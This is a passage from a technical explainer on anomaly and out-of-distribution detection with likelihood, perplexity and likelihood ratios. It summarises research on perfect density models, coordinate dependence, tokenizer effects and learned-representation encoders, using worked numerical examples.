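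A perfect model of the normal entries gives the lowest probability to backups, which the intruder seldom produces. The perfect model's AUROC, counting ties as half, is 0.64. The wrong model gives password changes far too low a probability and has an AUROC of 0.81. Its probabilities are proportional to the likelihood ratio of normal to intruder entries, so no other score could do better on this example. Nobody could build the wrong model on purpose without knowing the intruder's habits, but a badly fitted model may come close to it by chance. In one of their experiments, a partly trained model detected unusual inputs better than the true distribution.

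If the two kinds of input never overlap, the result reverses. A perfect model then gives every unusual input a probability of zero and every normal input a probability above zero, so its AUROC is 1. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath argue that the image collections don't overlap, because nobody would expect ever to draw a house number from a distribution of animals and vehicles. If so, a model that gives house numbers a high likelihood must be wrong about them. They also show that a model can make this error even when it generates good images and has a good held-out likelihood.

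Text can fit either description. A restaurant review has practically no chance of appearing among news headlines, so a model that gives one a high likelihood probably fits the headlines poorly. A language model cannot give any text a probability of exactly zero, because a softmax always produces positive numbers. But an intruder's entry may match a routine one exactly, and then the two kinds of input overlap. Cases such as news on a new topic fall in between, and it is hard to say what probability a perfect model would assign them.

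### A perfect density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, question the assumption that the image collections never overlap, because even slight random noise in the pixels gives every possible image some density under both distributions. Their main argument is that a point's density depends on the units and coordinates used to describe it, which holds for any continuous data, even with a perfect model.

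For example, suppose a measurement x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x, so small values look unusual. One engineer records x, a second records x², and a third records x⁴. All three have the same information, because each number determines the others.

| Recorded value | Density when x = 0.1 | Density when x = 0.9 | More unusual by density |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 | x = 0.1 |
| x² | 1 | 1 | Neither |
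| x⁴ | 50 | 0.62 | x = 0.9 |

Density is probability per unit volume, so a change of coordinates that stretches or squeezes a region changes its density but not its probability. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, an invertible change of coordinates can give every point any positive density. They also prove that such a change can swap the densities of a normal point and an unusual one while leaving the overall distribution the same. Typicality tests have the same weakness because they use densities too. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives an example in which a transformation leaves no low-density region for a detector to search.

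A ratio of two densities avoids the problem, because the change in volume scales both densities by the same factor, which cancels. If the background density of x is 1 everywhere, the ratio at x = 0.1 is 0.2 in all three versions. The engineer still has to choose the background density, but that choice is an explicit assumption about what unusual inputs look like. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that a likelihood ratio is a principled method and not just a fix for a failed one.

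A text has a probability, not a density, and renaming the tokens or storing them in another invertible code does not change that probability. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their proof does not apply directly to discrete data, but they point out that somebody has to decide which inputs count as different, and they name tokenization as one such arbitrary choice.

To see why that decision matters, suppose half of all normal log entries record a login, each with a random four-digit session number, and one entry in 10,000 reads "audit log cleared".

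| Entry | Probability with session numbers | Probability with numbers replaced by a generic word |
|---|---|---|
| One particular login | 0.00005 | 0.5 |
| "audit log cleared" | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

With the numbers included, the true probability of any one login is half that of clearing the audit log, so a perfect model would rank the routine login as more unusual. Replacing the numbers, as Pospieszny and colleagues replace addresses and paths, reverses the order without changing the events.

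Per-token scores also depend on the tokenizer, as the earlier example with two tokenizers showed. The coordinate argument therefore applies to text in a weaker form. Re-encoding cannot make the probability of a fixed set of texts arbitrary, but the choice of preprocessing and divisor can still change which text looks more unusual.

### Low perplexity alongside a wrong prediction

A proof from 2026 concerns what averaging can hide. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, study a task in which a left-to-right transformer has to copy a string of zeros and ones. Their argument has three steps:

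1. Suppose the model copies a certain kind of string correctly and confidently at every length, such as a string made only of zeros.
2. Earlier work shows that, for a wide class of transformers, some other string of the same length must have almost the same effect on the output once the strings are long enough. One example is the same run of zeros with a 1 at the end.
3. The model therefore copies the second string as if it were the first and gets the last bit wrong. The surprisal of one wrong bit has an upper limit in practice, so its share of the average shrinks towards zero as the string grows.

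If the model copies the first string with certainty, the perplexity of the second approaches 1, the lowest possible value, even though the copy is always wrong. Suppose a model gives probability 0.999 to each of the first 999 bits of a 1,000-bit string and 0.001 to the last. The total surprisal is 7.9, compared with 1.0 for a correct copy, but perplexity rises only from 1.001 to 1.008.

The predicted trend appeared in tests with a small transformer and with Gemma 3, a 4-billion-parameter language model. Gemma's results were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted the end of its answer early.

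The proof shows that such strings exist, but not that they are common. It also concerns whether an output is correct rather than whether an input is unusual. Still, it shows that even an exact likelihood does not protect a detector from the problems averaging causes. Veličković and colleagues note that most of the argument depends on the average rather than on surprisal itself. Checking tokens separately, as suggested earlier, would expose the wrong bit.

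They also show that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. If a model always predicts one of two answers with the same confidence, then

average surprisal = −a × ln(c) − (1 − a) × ln(1 − c),

where a is its accuracy and c its confidence. A model with 80% accuracy and 80% confidence scores 0.50. One with 85% accuracy and 99% confidence scores 0.70, because its rare mistakes cost so much. In their experiments, shifts in the data were a key reason why perplexity picked the less accurate model. An engineer who chooses a detector's model by its perplexity on held-out data may run into the same problem.

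### Likelihood on learned representations

*Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) argues that likelihood works well if the model is not applied to raw pixels. They pass each image through a pretrained encoder, a network that turns it into a list of several hundred or more numbers. They train a diffusion model on the lists from normal images and use it to estimate the likelihood of lists from new images. On raw pixels, their diffusion model still gave house numbers a higher likelihood than photographs. On the encoder's output, likelihood separated the two collections much better.

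The larger test used ImageNet as the normal data and four other image collections as the unusual data. The table gives the average AUROC for likelihood and for a simpler score, the distance to nearby normal images in the same representation. Neither score uses labels, although the encoders in the first and fourth rows were trained on labelled images.

| Encoder | Likelihood | Nearest neighbours |
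|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.952 | 0.925 |
| DINOv2 | 0.932 | 0.931 |
| DINO | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| RepVGG | 0.820 | 0.878 |
| MAE | 0.638 | 0.666 |

The encoder mattered far more than the score, also on microscope images of tissue, where the task was to detect tumours after training on healthy tissue. Likelihood had an AUROC of 0.894 with an encoder trained on tissue images and 0.613 with one trained on ordinary photographs.

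Ding and colleagues also tested whether a better likelihood model makes a better detector. They trained diffusion models on representations from the encoder DINOv2, varying the number of layers, learning rate and training time. The models that gave held-out normal images a higher likelihood also detected unusual ones more accurately. This is good evidence that reducing misfit can help, although it comes from a single encoder. The experiment does not test noise or bias, because the models themselves differed, not just the way of computing their likelihoods.

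These results can be reconciled with Le Lan and Dinh. An encoder is a choice of coordinates, and a good one places images with different content far apart. Likelihood detected unusual images well with encoders that suited the task and poorly with others, as one would expect if density is meaningful only relative to a representation.

The evidence for text is mixed. The Mahalanobis distance is a simple likelihood on a language model's embeddings, and on Pythia-160M it did worse on average than ordinary perplexity. A more flexible likelihood model and a stronger encoder might do better.

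### When a more exact score should help

The conditions below are inferences from the arithmetic and from these studies, most of which used images. A direct test would hold a language model fixed, improve only the estimate of its likelihood, and measure detection on the same texts.

Removing noise should help when the noise is large compared with the spread of scores among normal texts. An engineer can check this without any unusual examples by scoring the same held-out texts twice with different random masks. In the opening example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, a tenth of the spread, lowers AUROC by only 0.001, so further passes would gain almost nothing.

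Removing bias should help if the bias makes unusual texts look more normal relative to the rest. To check, an engineer could score a few hundred normal texts and some deliberately altered ones with both a fast approximate score and the exact one. If the difference between the two scores is about the same for every text, the approximate score will detect unusual texts just as well. DUEL complicates this comparison because its exact likelihood comes from a different distribution than the one whose likelihood the ELBO bounds.

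Neither improvement helps much unless the exact likelihood is lower for unusual inputs than for normal ones. It often is for changes of style or domain, so a less noisy score should catch more of them. Left-to-right perplexity is already exact for its model, yet it detects new topics and repetitive text poorly. For these inputs, one extra forward pass through a background model, to form a likelihood ratio, is probably a better use of computation than hundreds of passes to refine the first score. A larger model may not help either, since size made little difference to the ratio on unusual requests.
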